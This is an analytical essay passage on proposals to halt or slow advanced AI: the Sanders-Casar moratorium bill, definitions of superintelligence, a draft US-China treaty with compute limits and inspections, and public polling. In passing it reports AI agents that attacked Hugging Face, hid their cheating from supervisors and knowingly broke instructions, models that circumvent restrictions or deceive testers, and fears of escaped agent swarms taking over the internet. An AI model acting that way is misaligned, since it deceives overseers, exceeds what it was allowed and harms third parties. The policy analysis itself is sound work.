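The same gap affects proposals to make AI public infrastructure, because a government could not build a large public data centre during the moratorium and might find it difficult afterwards. One condition for ending the moratorium is a law ensuring that new AI data centres receive no government subsidy for construction, upgrading or operation. Sanders surely had private companies in mind, but a data centre that the government pays for is hard to describe as unsubsidised. Someone who supports both this bill and public AI would want to amend that clause.

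The other conditions are broad. Congress would have to pass one or more laws to ensure that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release;
- workers share in the economic gains, with policies to prevent AI from displacing them and to distribute the companies' wealth;
- new data centres do not raise anybody's electricity bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment;
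- affected communities can approve or reject each project;
- the projects create union jobs with strong labour standards.

Together these conditions amount to most of a political programme on AI, and some may be impossible to meet literally. For example, a law can require a data centre to pay for its own power lines, but it cannot guarantee that the centre's demand will never push up the price of electricity. A later Congress could end the moratorium by passing another law even if the conditions were unmet, so the list is mainly a statement of what Sanders wants in exchange for ending it.

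The Secretary of Energy would enforce the ban and could issue subpoenas, send written questions, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. The secretary would also publish quarterly reports on each data centre's water and energy use, noise, emissions and wages. The U.S. Senate text does not set a fine or a prison term for building despite the ban. The permit rule would do little to deter a company that already had its permits and expected to need no more, although the government could presumably ask a court to stop the work.

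The bill's export clause would require the Commerce Department to prohibit exports of chips, computers, networking equipment and data storage for use in AI data centres, or for training or running AI models at scale, to any country, including allies, without laws comparable to those on the list. No country is known to have all of these laws, and the United States would not have them when the ban took effect. The prohibition would also cover resale within a country, so a French company that already owned American chips could not sell them to a French data centre. The clause has no end date, so even if Congress met every condition and lifted the moratorium at home, exports to countries without similar laws would remain illegal.

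Sanders evidently intends the clause to stop companies from getting around a national moratorium by moving construction abroad. The clause would be severe for countries that want their own AI, and it would give foreign governments a strong reason to buy chips elsewhere.

### Maine, Westminster and a San Francisco court

A state can pass a data-centre moratorium more easily than Congress can. In 2026, both chambers of Maine's legislature passed LD 307, which would have stopped the building of data centres of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, objecting that it had no exemption for a project planned at a former paper mill in the town of Jay. State moratoria are mostly about local matters such as power bills, water and land. They are a weak way to slow AI, because a company that cannot build in Maine can build in another state.

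In the United Kingdom, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has proposed a bill to prohibit superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter supporting action, but the government refused, and bills without government support seldom become law. A British ban would have some effect, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and Parliament has no power over what they build in their own countries.

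In November 2026 Public Citizen, an American consumer-rights group, and other nonprofits tried to stop AI development under existing law. They sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, they argue that the companies are breaking California's laws on unfair business practices, and cite the companies' own warnings about the danger to humanity as evidence.

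The theory has some strengths. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids business practices that are "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent", and a practice can be unfair without breaking any other law. Judges can order a company to stop such practices. A company would also struggle to argue that a danger is imaginary after its executives had described it to Congress.

The plaintiffs still face serious obstacles. A private party can sue under this law only if the practice has already cost it money or property, and a future risk of human extinction does not meet that requirement. However, California's Supreme Court accepted in 2023 that an organisation can qualify by spending its resources to counter a practice that threatens its mission, which may help groups such as Public Citizen. A judge may also think that Congress should make a decision of this size. An order to stop developing "the most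 advanced models" would have to be clear enough for engineers to obey, so the court, like the legislators, would need to define the term.

### Would the Sanders-Casar bill outlaw today's AI?

Claude Mythos 5, the Anthropic model that METR tested in June 2026, is a convenient test case for the bill's definitions. Later models are more capable, so any provision that would make Mythos 5 illegal would probably make them illegal too.

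The wording of 3 September would very likely have covered Mythos 5, which can do a broad range of tasks at least as well as most people, including writing software, translating between dozens of languages, summarising legal documents and solving difficult problems in mathematics. It might also have covered models from 2023, which could already do much of this better than an average adult. If so, the wording was too broad for a ban on superintelligence.

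The later wording gives a less certain result because the published accounts of the bill don't say whose performance counts or how to count domains. Mythos 5 beats an average adult at many tasks, but the lapses that METR saw in its research work would be rarer in a good scientist. Nobody has an agreed list of everything the human mind does, so "most" has no settled meaning here. Suppose one tester lists 100 desk tasks and the model beats people at 60 of them. By that list it is superintelligent. If a second tester adds 50 tasks, such as calming a frightened child, running a small business for a year or learning to drive, and the model beats people at none of these, its total is 60 out of 150, or 40 percent, and it is legal.

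The most sensible reading of the definition compares a model with competent people across all human work, and by that standard Mythos 5 is not superintelligent. If the bill contained only this definition, Reason's claim that the bill would criminalise today's AI would be an exaggeration.

The precursor traits make the charge much stronger. Reason relied chiefly on the sponsors' press release, in which they said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list of precursor traits. The sponsors could hardly argue in court that no existing system has these traits, because they cited existing systems to show why the bill is needed.

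Independent evidence mostly supports their claims. The attack on Hugging Face and the incidents at Anthropic leave little doubt about the claim of hacking. The evidence of deception is nearly as clear. Axios reported that the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions.

Whether existing systems automate AI research depends on what "automate" means. By August 2026 AI systems were completing 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*. Anthropic's models qualify if the word means doing part of the work, but not if it means doing all of it. The *Technical primer* that the British government's AI Security Institute published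 in November noted that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

A model can also qualify by "greatly" accelerating research. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The estimate's uncertainty range was about 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A threefold speed-up would surely count as "greatly" accelerating research, but a 30 percent one probably would not. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which it sets at roughly a doubling. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, thought Anthropic had already met that threshold, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research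 right now*.

Reason is therefore right about the leading general-purpose models, but its criticism does not apply to AI as a whole. Spam filters, programs that read X-rays and satnavs have none of the five traits, and Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. Covering today's frontier models may not be a mistake, either. Sanders and Casar believe that companies have already lost control of these models, and on that view a ban that exempted them would be pointless.

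The bill's ban on precursor traits covers possession and deployment, so read literally it would require companies to withdraw their best current models or remove the traits, which nobody knows how to do reliably. The sponsors have not made this very clear. They describe a permanent ban on a future technology and a temporary pause that would leave existing models in use. The ban on precursor traits could also reach anyone who had downloaded a sufficiently capable open-weight model. A hobbyist who did not know what the model could do would probably not be reckless, but a company that had published test results showing that its model could break into computers could not claim ignorance.

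A recklessness standard gives developers a reason to test less. If a developer tests its models thoroughly and publishes the results, those results could be used to prosecute it, while a developer that tests as little as possible can plead that it did not know of the danger. Legislators could address this by making the tests compulsory, or by protecting companies that promptly report a dangerous trait and shut the system down. The requirement to submit plans to the new department might help, but only once the department existed.

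### Capability, dangerous traits or computing power

Sanders and Casar use three kinds of definition in one bill because a definition by capability tends to apply too late, and a ban on development needs some earlier sign of superintelligence. Defining superintelligence by capability is natural, since people fear superhuman abilities, but developers can measure a system's abilities only after they have trained it. If a company learns on the last day of training that its model beats people at most things, it has already committed the crime, and the public is already exposed to the danger. The clause about destroying humanity has an even worse version of this problem, because no safe test could show that a system was able to do it.

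Some proposals would ban AI systems with dangerous traits, such as the ability to deceive humans or modify their own functions. These traits are close to the actual harm, and testers already look for several of them. But most are dual-use. A model that can find flaws in a company's software can help people repair them or break in, and one that can explain how a virus spreads may help a terrorist as well as a vaccine researcher. Other traits are common. Pluribus, a program that beat professional poker players in 2019, bluffed, which is deceiving humans in the ordinary sense. Many coding agents can rewrite their own instructions or tools, which might count as modifying their own functions. So a definition by trait will usually cover too many systems unless legislators specify how much of the trait is needed and in what circumstances. It can also miss the most dangerous models, because a model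 that is very good at deceiving people may deceive its testers.

Computing power is far easier to measure, and developers know roughly how much they will use before they start training. An Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022, can perform nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in training it might achieve 40 percent of that. At this rate, reaching the threshold of 10²⁵ operations would take one chip about 800 years, 10,000 chips about a month and 100,000 chips about three days. The European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models above the same threshold pose systemic risks, and MIRI's draft treaty also relies on limits of this kind.

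Computing power is only a proxy for ability, and it becomes a worse one as methods improve. If researchers cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 3 × 10²⁵ operations today would need 10²⁵ next year and about 3.3 × 10²⁴ the year after. It would then be well under the limit but just as dangerous. A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one and obtain much of its ability with a fraction of the computation. The limit would also apply to a huge weather or protein-folding model that could not deceive or hack anyone. Lawmakers can lower the limit over time, but each reduction would restrict more harmless work and add more people to monitor.

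How much these errors matter depends on the consequences of crossing the line. Under the European rules, a developer that passes 10²⁵ operations must test its model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. If the model is harmless, the developer has wasted some time and money. A mistake under the Sanders-Casar bill could close a company or put an engineer in prison. American courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids, and phrases such as "greatly accelerate" would invite that challenge.

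This suggests that the government should use computing power to decide whom to inspect, and dangerous traits, with specified tests and thresholds, to decide what to forbid. The charter system Sanders and Casar plan for after the pause is fairly close to this. But their ban on precursor traits attaches the heaviest penalties to the least precise of the three definitions.

In November, Casar told a podcast that a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be an important priority in the next Congress and might attract Republicans. Asked how it would work, he pointed to the existing bill, but as Reason noticed, that bill uses the term once and doesn't define it, so he will need a definition. AISI uses the term only for full automation, in which no human intervention is necessary, but a company could escape a ban on that by paying one employee to approve each step. If Casar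 instead limits the share of research that AI may do, he will have to decide how to measure that share, and Anthropic would already have exceeded a limit much below 26 percent in August.

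## Could a ban be agreed and enforced across borders?

A country that bans advanced AI on its own stops only the companies within its reach. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Most advocates of a ban therefore want a treaty. Governments would have to want to sign it, and each would need a way to know that the others were complying.

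### When would a state agree to stop?

Suppose two rival states must each decide whether to stop developing frontier AI. The tables below show how much one state values each outcome, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). The other state has the same preferences. In the first table, each state's best outcome is to have advanced AI when its rival does not.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival stops | Rival continues |
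|---|---|---|
| State stops | 3 | 1 |
| State continues | 4 | 2 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each state scores one point more by continuing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore continue and get 2 points each, although both would have preferred to stop together and get 3 each.

In the next table, leaders believe that superintelligence is so dangerous that winning the race is worse than not having one.

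| Stag hunt | Rival stops | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| State stops | 4 | 1 |
| State continues | 3 | 2 |

Now the best choice depends on what the rival will do. If p is the chance that the rival stops, stopping is worth 4p + (1 − p) on average and continuing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so stopping is better whenever p is above 50 percent. The name "stag hunt" comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

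The 50 percent figure depends on the numbers in the table. If a government thinks that stopping alone would be a disaster, worth −4 instead of 1, it has to be about 86 percent sure that its rival will stop too. Governments that fear each other's armies probably need a level of confidence closer to 86 percent than 50.

Much of the dispute over whether a ban is feasible is about which payoff table applies, and that depends on how dangerous leaders think superintelligence is. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma, if anyone continues, there is a probability x that everyone dies, an outcome worth nothing. Continuing alone is then worth 4(1 − x), which is less than the 3 each side gets if both stop once x is greater than 25 percent. Above that point, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt.

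Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction should be enough to make governments act. With these numbers, that risk isn't enough, because continuing alone would still be worth 3.6. The same risk would be enough if leaders valued supremacy at 3.2, only slightly more than a joint halt. So two governments that agree about the danger could still disagree about a treaty because one cares more about winning.

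Verification matters most in a stag hunt. There, a state that is confident its rival has stopped wants to stop too, so good inspections could almost be enough on their own. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state with the same confidence would want to race ahead, so a treaty would also need punishments. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability d, and a caught cheat loses L points, cheating stops being worthwhile when d × L is greater than 1. The obvious punishment is for the other state to resume development, which leaves both with 2 points. This would be a good deterrent if inspectors found the cheating within weeks, but it would be useless if the cheat had already built a superintelligence.

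### How inspectors would check

The draft by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed public attempt at such a treaty. The United States and China would form an executive council, which other powers might join later. A technical body under the council would do the daily work. The draft relies on the fact that training a frontier model still takes thousands of expensive chips.

Inspectors could help enforce a ban by tracking AI chips, which few companies can make. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Under the proposed agreement, inspectors would follow every new AI chip from the factory to a registered data centre. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and member countries would normally refuse to sell them to non-members.

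Taiwan is an awkward case because it makes most AI chips, but China does not accept that it is a state. Taiwan never formally joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in its own right, but it lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the United States. The drafters hope for a similar arrangement for AI.

**Registering and inspecting data centres.** Within 120 days, each country would have to find and register every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, recording locations and serial numbers. In 2025, 16 of these chips cost about $500,000, so the rule would affect hardly any hobbyists. Companies would keep their data centres but would have to accept permanent monitoring, which might include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power and heat.

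Inspectors would also have to tell training apart from ordinary use. One way is to limit the speed of the connections between chips. With the methods of 2025, chips training a model together have to exchange far more data than chips only running one, so slow connections would prevent training but still allow ordinary use. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the owner's declared work and check whether the results matched. If nobody could verify what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

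**Limiting training runs.** Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold for the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ could use only techniques on an approved list and would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who could examine all the code and data. Smaller runs would need no permission. Existing models could stay in use but could receive no more than 10²³ operations of further training. The technical body could make exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

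These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train and would have been illegal.

The limit on unregistered chips supports the limits on training. On either of two estimates, somebody with 16 H100s could reach 10²² operations, the size at which monitoring begins, but would find it impractical to reach 10²⁴, the size that the treaty forbids. In practice an H100 manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 16 of them would need about 18 days to reach the first size and about five years to reach the second. Scher and colleagues give 7.3 days and two years, because they assume that the chips do less precise arithmetic, which is faster, and spend half their time at full speed.

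Hidden clusters of more than 16 chips are a bigger worry. The table shows how easily the drafters think governments could find a cluster, and how long the cluster would take to perform a given number of operations at 4 × 10¹⁴ a second per chip. In the last column, that number is 10²⁶, roughly the scale of the largest training runs of 2025.

| H100 chips | How easy to find | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations |
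|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Allowed without monitoring | 5 years | 500 years |
| 100 | Quite difficult below this size | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | Probably easy | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | Easy | 7 hours | 29 days |

A violator with 1,000 hidden chips could therefore exceed the treaty's limit in a month, and the drafters do not know whether anyone would notice. But it could not secretly repeat the largest training runs of 2025 in any useful time. In its first years, the treaty would be much better at preventing a secret frontier project than at enforcing its limit.

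**Protecting whistleblowers.** The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. Satellites can spot a large data centre by its size and heat, but not a dozen people improving an algorithm, so inspectors would need people to tell them about banned research. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers. Members would have to protect anyone who reported a violation, offer them and their families asylum, and treat confidentiality agreements that forbid such reports as void.

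The small number of researchers involved makes whistleblowing a more plausible way to detect secret projects. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, and report a common belief that only hundreds of them are critical to frontier work. A secret project would probably need some of those people, and any of them could report it. But a government that imprisons people for talking to foreigners could make the promise of protection worthless, and asylum would help informants only once they got out of the country.

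### Two weaknesses in the draft

The first weakness is political. A member that suspects another can ask for a "challenge inspection", and the suspect must open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision. But the council decides by consensus, and at first its only members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, and both countries would still have their spies and satellites, but the gap is odd because these are the two countries that most need to check on each other.

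The draft requires inspectors from both the United States and China to approve every training run above 10²² operations, so an official from either country could stop a medium-sized project in the other. The drafters admit that their plan gives up the American lead in AI and could expose sensitive information.

The other weakness comes from AI progress since the drafters wrote. Their scheme prevents people from training new models but lets them keep running old ones. The drafters explain that it is much easier to check that nobody is creating a new AI than to check that an existing one is not doing dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence. In August 2025 this gap mattered little, because existing models did not seem capable enough to help much with such work. A year later, AI systems were completing about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development with only high-level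 supervision.

A treaty signed now would need inspectors to monitor what people use models for as well as what they train, and Scher and colleagues warn that this might be more expensive or even impossible. The alternative is to restrict the models themselves, but then the treaty could no longer allow everyone to keep the AI they already have.

### How long would a fixed limit last?

A fixed limit on computing power restricts less as methods improve, so how long a treaty stays useful depends on the pace of improvement. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 Epoch AI newsletter that gives his own views, Anson Ho guesses that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about tenfold each year. He puts an 80 percent chance on the true figure being between twofold and fiftyfold, and says his guess might change from day to day. The rate is hard to measure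 because developers often keep the size of their training runs secret and benchmarks soon become too easy to be useful. Published estimates range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets a much higher figure by measuring how much less compute later models need to match an earlier one. This is close to the problem a treaty's enforcers would face, since a violator would be trying to copy abilities that others had already demonstrated. But the figure depends on weightings that the analyst chose subjectively.

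The next table shows how each rate would affect the draft's limits. It starts with a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train on the day the treaty takes effect. Once a model with the same ability takes only 10²² operations, anyone could train it on 16 unregistered chips in 18 days without asking permission.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Needed after one year | Time until 10²² is enough |
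|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 × 10²³ | 6.6 years |
| 3 times (the drafters' figure) | 3.3 × 10²³ | 4.2 years |
| 10 times (Ho's guess) | 10²³ | 2 years |
| 50 times | 2 × 10²² | 14 months |
| 60 times (MIRI's estimate) | 1.7 × 10²² | 13 months |

Hidden chips would later be able to train larger models too. At Ho's rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in two years, which 1,000 hidden chips could perform in a month.

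The technical body could respond by lowering the limits. Its director could lower them immediately for 30 days, but keeping them lower would require both the United States and China to agree. If the limit for monitoring fell from 10²² to 10²⁰, a student who ran a single H100 for three days would need the approval of two governments. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous if progress continued, and they think it would be wrong to monitor these computers even if it were possible. This is their main reason for proposing to ban research as well as large training runs.

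How much such a ban would slow progress depends on where the gains come from. Ho thinks many come from a few inventions that help more at larger scales. In one experiment, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that pattern is general, limiting the size of training runs would itself slow the improvement of methods, and the table is too pessimistic.

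But Ho also credits much of the progress to better training data, including data that existing models write. In an early example, researchers trained a small model to imitate a larger one called BERT. The small model kept 97 percent of BERT's abilities and needed about 3 percent of the computation. Anyone could try something similar with the strong open-weight models that people have already downloaded. The draft would regulate new ways of preparing data, but this work would be hard to detect because it looks much like any other work on a computer.

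This kind of treaty would probably delay advanced AI by some years, though nobody can say whether by two or ten. That may be enough for someone who thinks researchers could learn to control advanced AI in that time. Scher and colleagues want the option of a halt lasting decades, which would require the research ban to work very well.

### What if a state cheats openly?

Under the draft, the response to a violation would begin with the usual measures, such as sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, the draft would authorise "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks on AI projects and military strikes on data centres. These could be aimed at countries that had never signed. A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still be attacked if it then tried to build superintelligence.

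The drafters point out that governments already use sabotage and military force in this way. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to wreck Iranian centrifuges, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, which limits how much these precedents show. An American strike on a data centre near Shanghai, or a Chinese one on a data centre in Texas, could start a nuclear war, and both governments know it. Treaty members could therefore threaten a small country with force fairly credibly, but the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI, would have to rely on each other's wish not to restart the race. That might be enough if each prefers to hold back as long as the other does (a stag hunt), but it would offer little protection if each prefers to race whatever the other does (a prisoner's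 dilemma).

### Three treaties and how they held

Governments have tried before to keep dangerous technologies in check by treaty, with mixed results.

| Treaty | How others check compliance | Whether it held |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (in force 1970) | International inspectors visit declared nuclear sites, with cameras, seals and sensors | Mostly. Four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons: three never joined and North Korea left |
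| Biological Weapons Convention (in force 1975) | No inspectorate; members exchange information about their laboratories | Badly at first. The Soviet Union ran a vast secret programme |
| Montreal Protocol (in force 1989) | Members report what they make and use; scientists measure the gases in the air | Very well. Members phased out nearly all of the chemicals it covers |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the drafters' favourite model, and AI chips resemble enriched uranium in that they are hard to make and can be counted. Nuclear inspectors monitor more than 700 declared sites, using about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade, but only nine have them today. American security guarantees and the cost of building a bomb are part of the reason, but the treaty clearly helped, even though its bargain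 is unequal.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop Iraq, a member, from hiding a weapons programme from inspectors who regularly visited its declared sites. They learned the programme's extent only after the Gulf War of 1991, and their agency then sought wider access, including to undeclared sites. A chip register would have the same flaw, because an accurate list of declared data centres would not reveal an undeclared one. North Korea's bomb made the world more dangerous, but the world can survive an occasional failure of a nuclear treaty. Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence built in breach of their proposed AI treaty could kill everyone.

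The Biological Weapons Convention shows the risk of a ban without inspections. The Soviet Union was one of its founding sponsors but secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Members spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, partly because it thought inspectors would miss weapons work and expose commercial secrets.

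AI research is hard to monitor for the same reasons as biology. It needs little space, and harmless projects look like dangerous ones. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would therefore resemble the nuclear treaty in its rules on chips, but the biological one in its rules on algorithms. Because better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed, controlling chips would become less effective each year, and the treaty would depend more on monitoring research.

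The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, had the best results and some unusual advantages. Industry had substitutes for the banned chemicals, rich countries paid poorer ones to switch, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Violations could also be detected in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

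A secret training run leaves no trace in the atmosphere, and no substitute would give a government everything it hopes to get from superintelligence. The draft does copy the trade restrictions, by reserving chips for members. This could be its most attractive feature for China. Members could normally sell AI chips to each other, so signing might restore China's access to American chips that it cannot now buy.

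### Where the United States and China stand

In the autumn of 2026, President Trump described AI as a race that the United States should win. At the United Nations on 22 September, he said the country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control the technology and added, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," according to China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The next day the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In early October Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that he again opposed global rules on 19 November, at the summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen.

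These are the views of someone who sees the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, or who doesn't think superintelligence is dangerous enough to need a treaty. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). Inspections would not change the mind of a president who holds either view.

China's leaders sound more open to cooperation. President Xi Jinping said in Washington in September that AI must develop under human control, and in Shenzhen he urged China and the United States to coordinate on safety. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts that the two countries took opposite positions at the Security Council.

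After Trump visited Beijing in May, the Chinese foreign ministry said that the two countries should "promote the development and improve the governance of AI", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). But neither this statement nor the earlier ones on human control and coordination included an offer of the slowdown that others have called for. China is also behind in the AI race, which gives it good reasons to praise international rules whatever it thinks of the danger. Letting American inspectors into its data centres would be the real test of its intentions, but the US has not asked for access.

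On 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the United States and China had agreed to a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one refers to "Super Intelligence", Trump's name for AI. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, noted that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Wu (2026), in the Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, likewise reported no major breakthroughs, although some experts thought the new working groups could keep problems from escalating.

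The dialogue had become more substantive by November. Before the Shenzhen summit, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported plans to share methods for testing AI and to set up a direct line for serious incidents. After the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

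A hotline between the United States and China could be very useful for preventing misunderstandings, but it would leave both countries free to train whatever they liked. If agents escaped from an American laboratory and attacked a Chinese bank, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a phone call might persuade Beijing that Washington had not ordered the attack.

Advocates of a treaty can still see the hotline as a start, and Scher and colleagues include one in their list of early steps. The Cold War offers some encouragement, since Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests the same year. But they didn't sign a treaty letting inspectors from each side visit the other's missile bases until 1987, and a 24-year wait for inspections would be too long for people who expect superintelligence within a few years.

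American restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China are another obstacle. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described new friction over them. A treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose would replace the restrictions with a shared tracking system, so the United States would have to give up its main means of staying ahead in exchange for the right to inspect.

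### The rest of the world

Other governments talk about AI far more than they used to. According to the Center on International Cooperation, 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's debate in September mentioned it, compared with five speeches four years earlier. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI (Aguirre, *Statement*, 2026). Guterres also wants a shared framework for managing risks, with independent oversight.

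Support for controls on AI does not imply support for a ban. President Emmanuel Macron of France asked for the means to audit AI models and said in the same speech that France intends to take part in the race to build them. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil attacked technology companies for promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries", but he proposed regulation as the remedy.

Countries without frontier developers still have some power. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to shut out AI companies that fail basic safety requirements and to halt recursive self-improvement. By shutting companies out, the European Union and other large markets could cost American companies a good deal of revenue without waiting for the US government to act. This would be a weak substitute for a treaty, because a company that expected to build superintelligence soon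 might accept the loss, and military projects don't depend on customers.

### What the public says

If voters wanted a ban badly enough, governments might change their positions. Polls in the United States and Britain find majorities for stopping or slowing AI, but their size depends on what the pollster asked.

In April 2023 YouGov told 20,810 American adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 69 percent were in favour. YouGov gave respondents the case for a pause but not the case against it, so the poll probably overstated support.

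A YouGov poll of 2,344 British adults in January 2025 dealt more directly with a ban. Sixty percent favoured outlawing the development of AI "smarter" than humans. ControlAI, which campaigns for such a law, commissioned the poll. The 64 percent figure that campaigners often quote comes from the Future of Life Institute's survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. It combines people who think nobody should ever develop superhuman AI with people who would allow it once it is proven safe and controllable. Only the first group wants a permanent ban like the one in the Sanders-Casar bill.

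In a Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults in the spring of 2025, 80 percent preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, and 9 percent preferred speed even if that meant fewer rules. This is better evidence than the other polls because the question mentioned a trade-off. But the question was about rules, and someone can want rules without wanting AI development to stop.

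In the same Gallup survey, 79 percent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many of the people who would accept slower progress for safety evidently also want their country to stay ahead. A treaty with China would require the United States to give up that lead and let Chinese inspectors into American data centres, and none of these polls asked whether people would agree to that.

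## Is slowing down a workable middle course?

Governments that would reject a ban might accept a slowdown, because their companies could keep building more capable AI. Supporters want development to go slowly enough for safety research and outside oversight to keep up. They would let a company build its next model once it had taken enough precautions, whereas the Sanders-Casar bill would forbid some models no matter how careful the company was.

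### What the employees asked for

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked only for US support in developing the tools to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown. They reasoned that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that nobody yet has the means to slow all the leading developers at once.

By 29 July, the day after publication, 1,171 employees had signed. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Anthropic's chief science officer and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. People of that rank have considerable influence over how fast their companies move, but they said they appealed to the US government because each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed but wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms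 voluntarily before the government got involved.

The request commits its signatories to very little. Someone who wants a ban could sign it, since a ban needs many of the same tools, and so could someone who hopes the tools are never used.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei called for tougher rules before he called for a slower pace. In June 2026 he wanted mandatory tests for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He also worried that legislators would act too late, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he likened political institutions to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who takes a whole day to say hello.

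By September Amodei had decided that companies must also slow down. He gave two reasons: AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next AI, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

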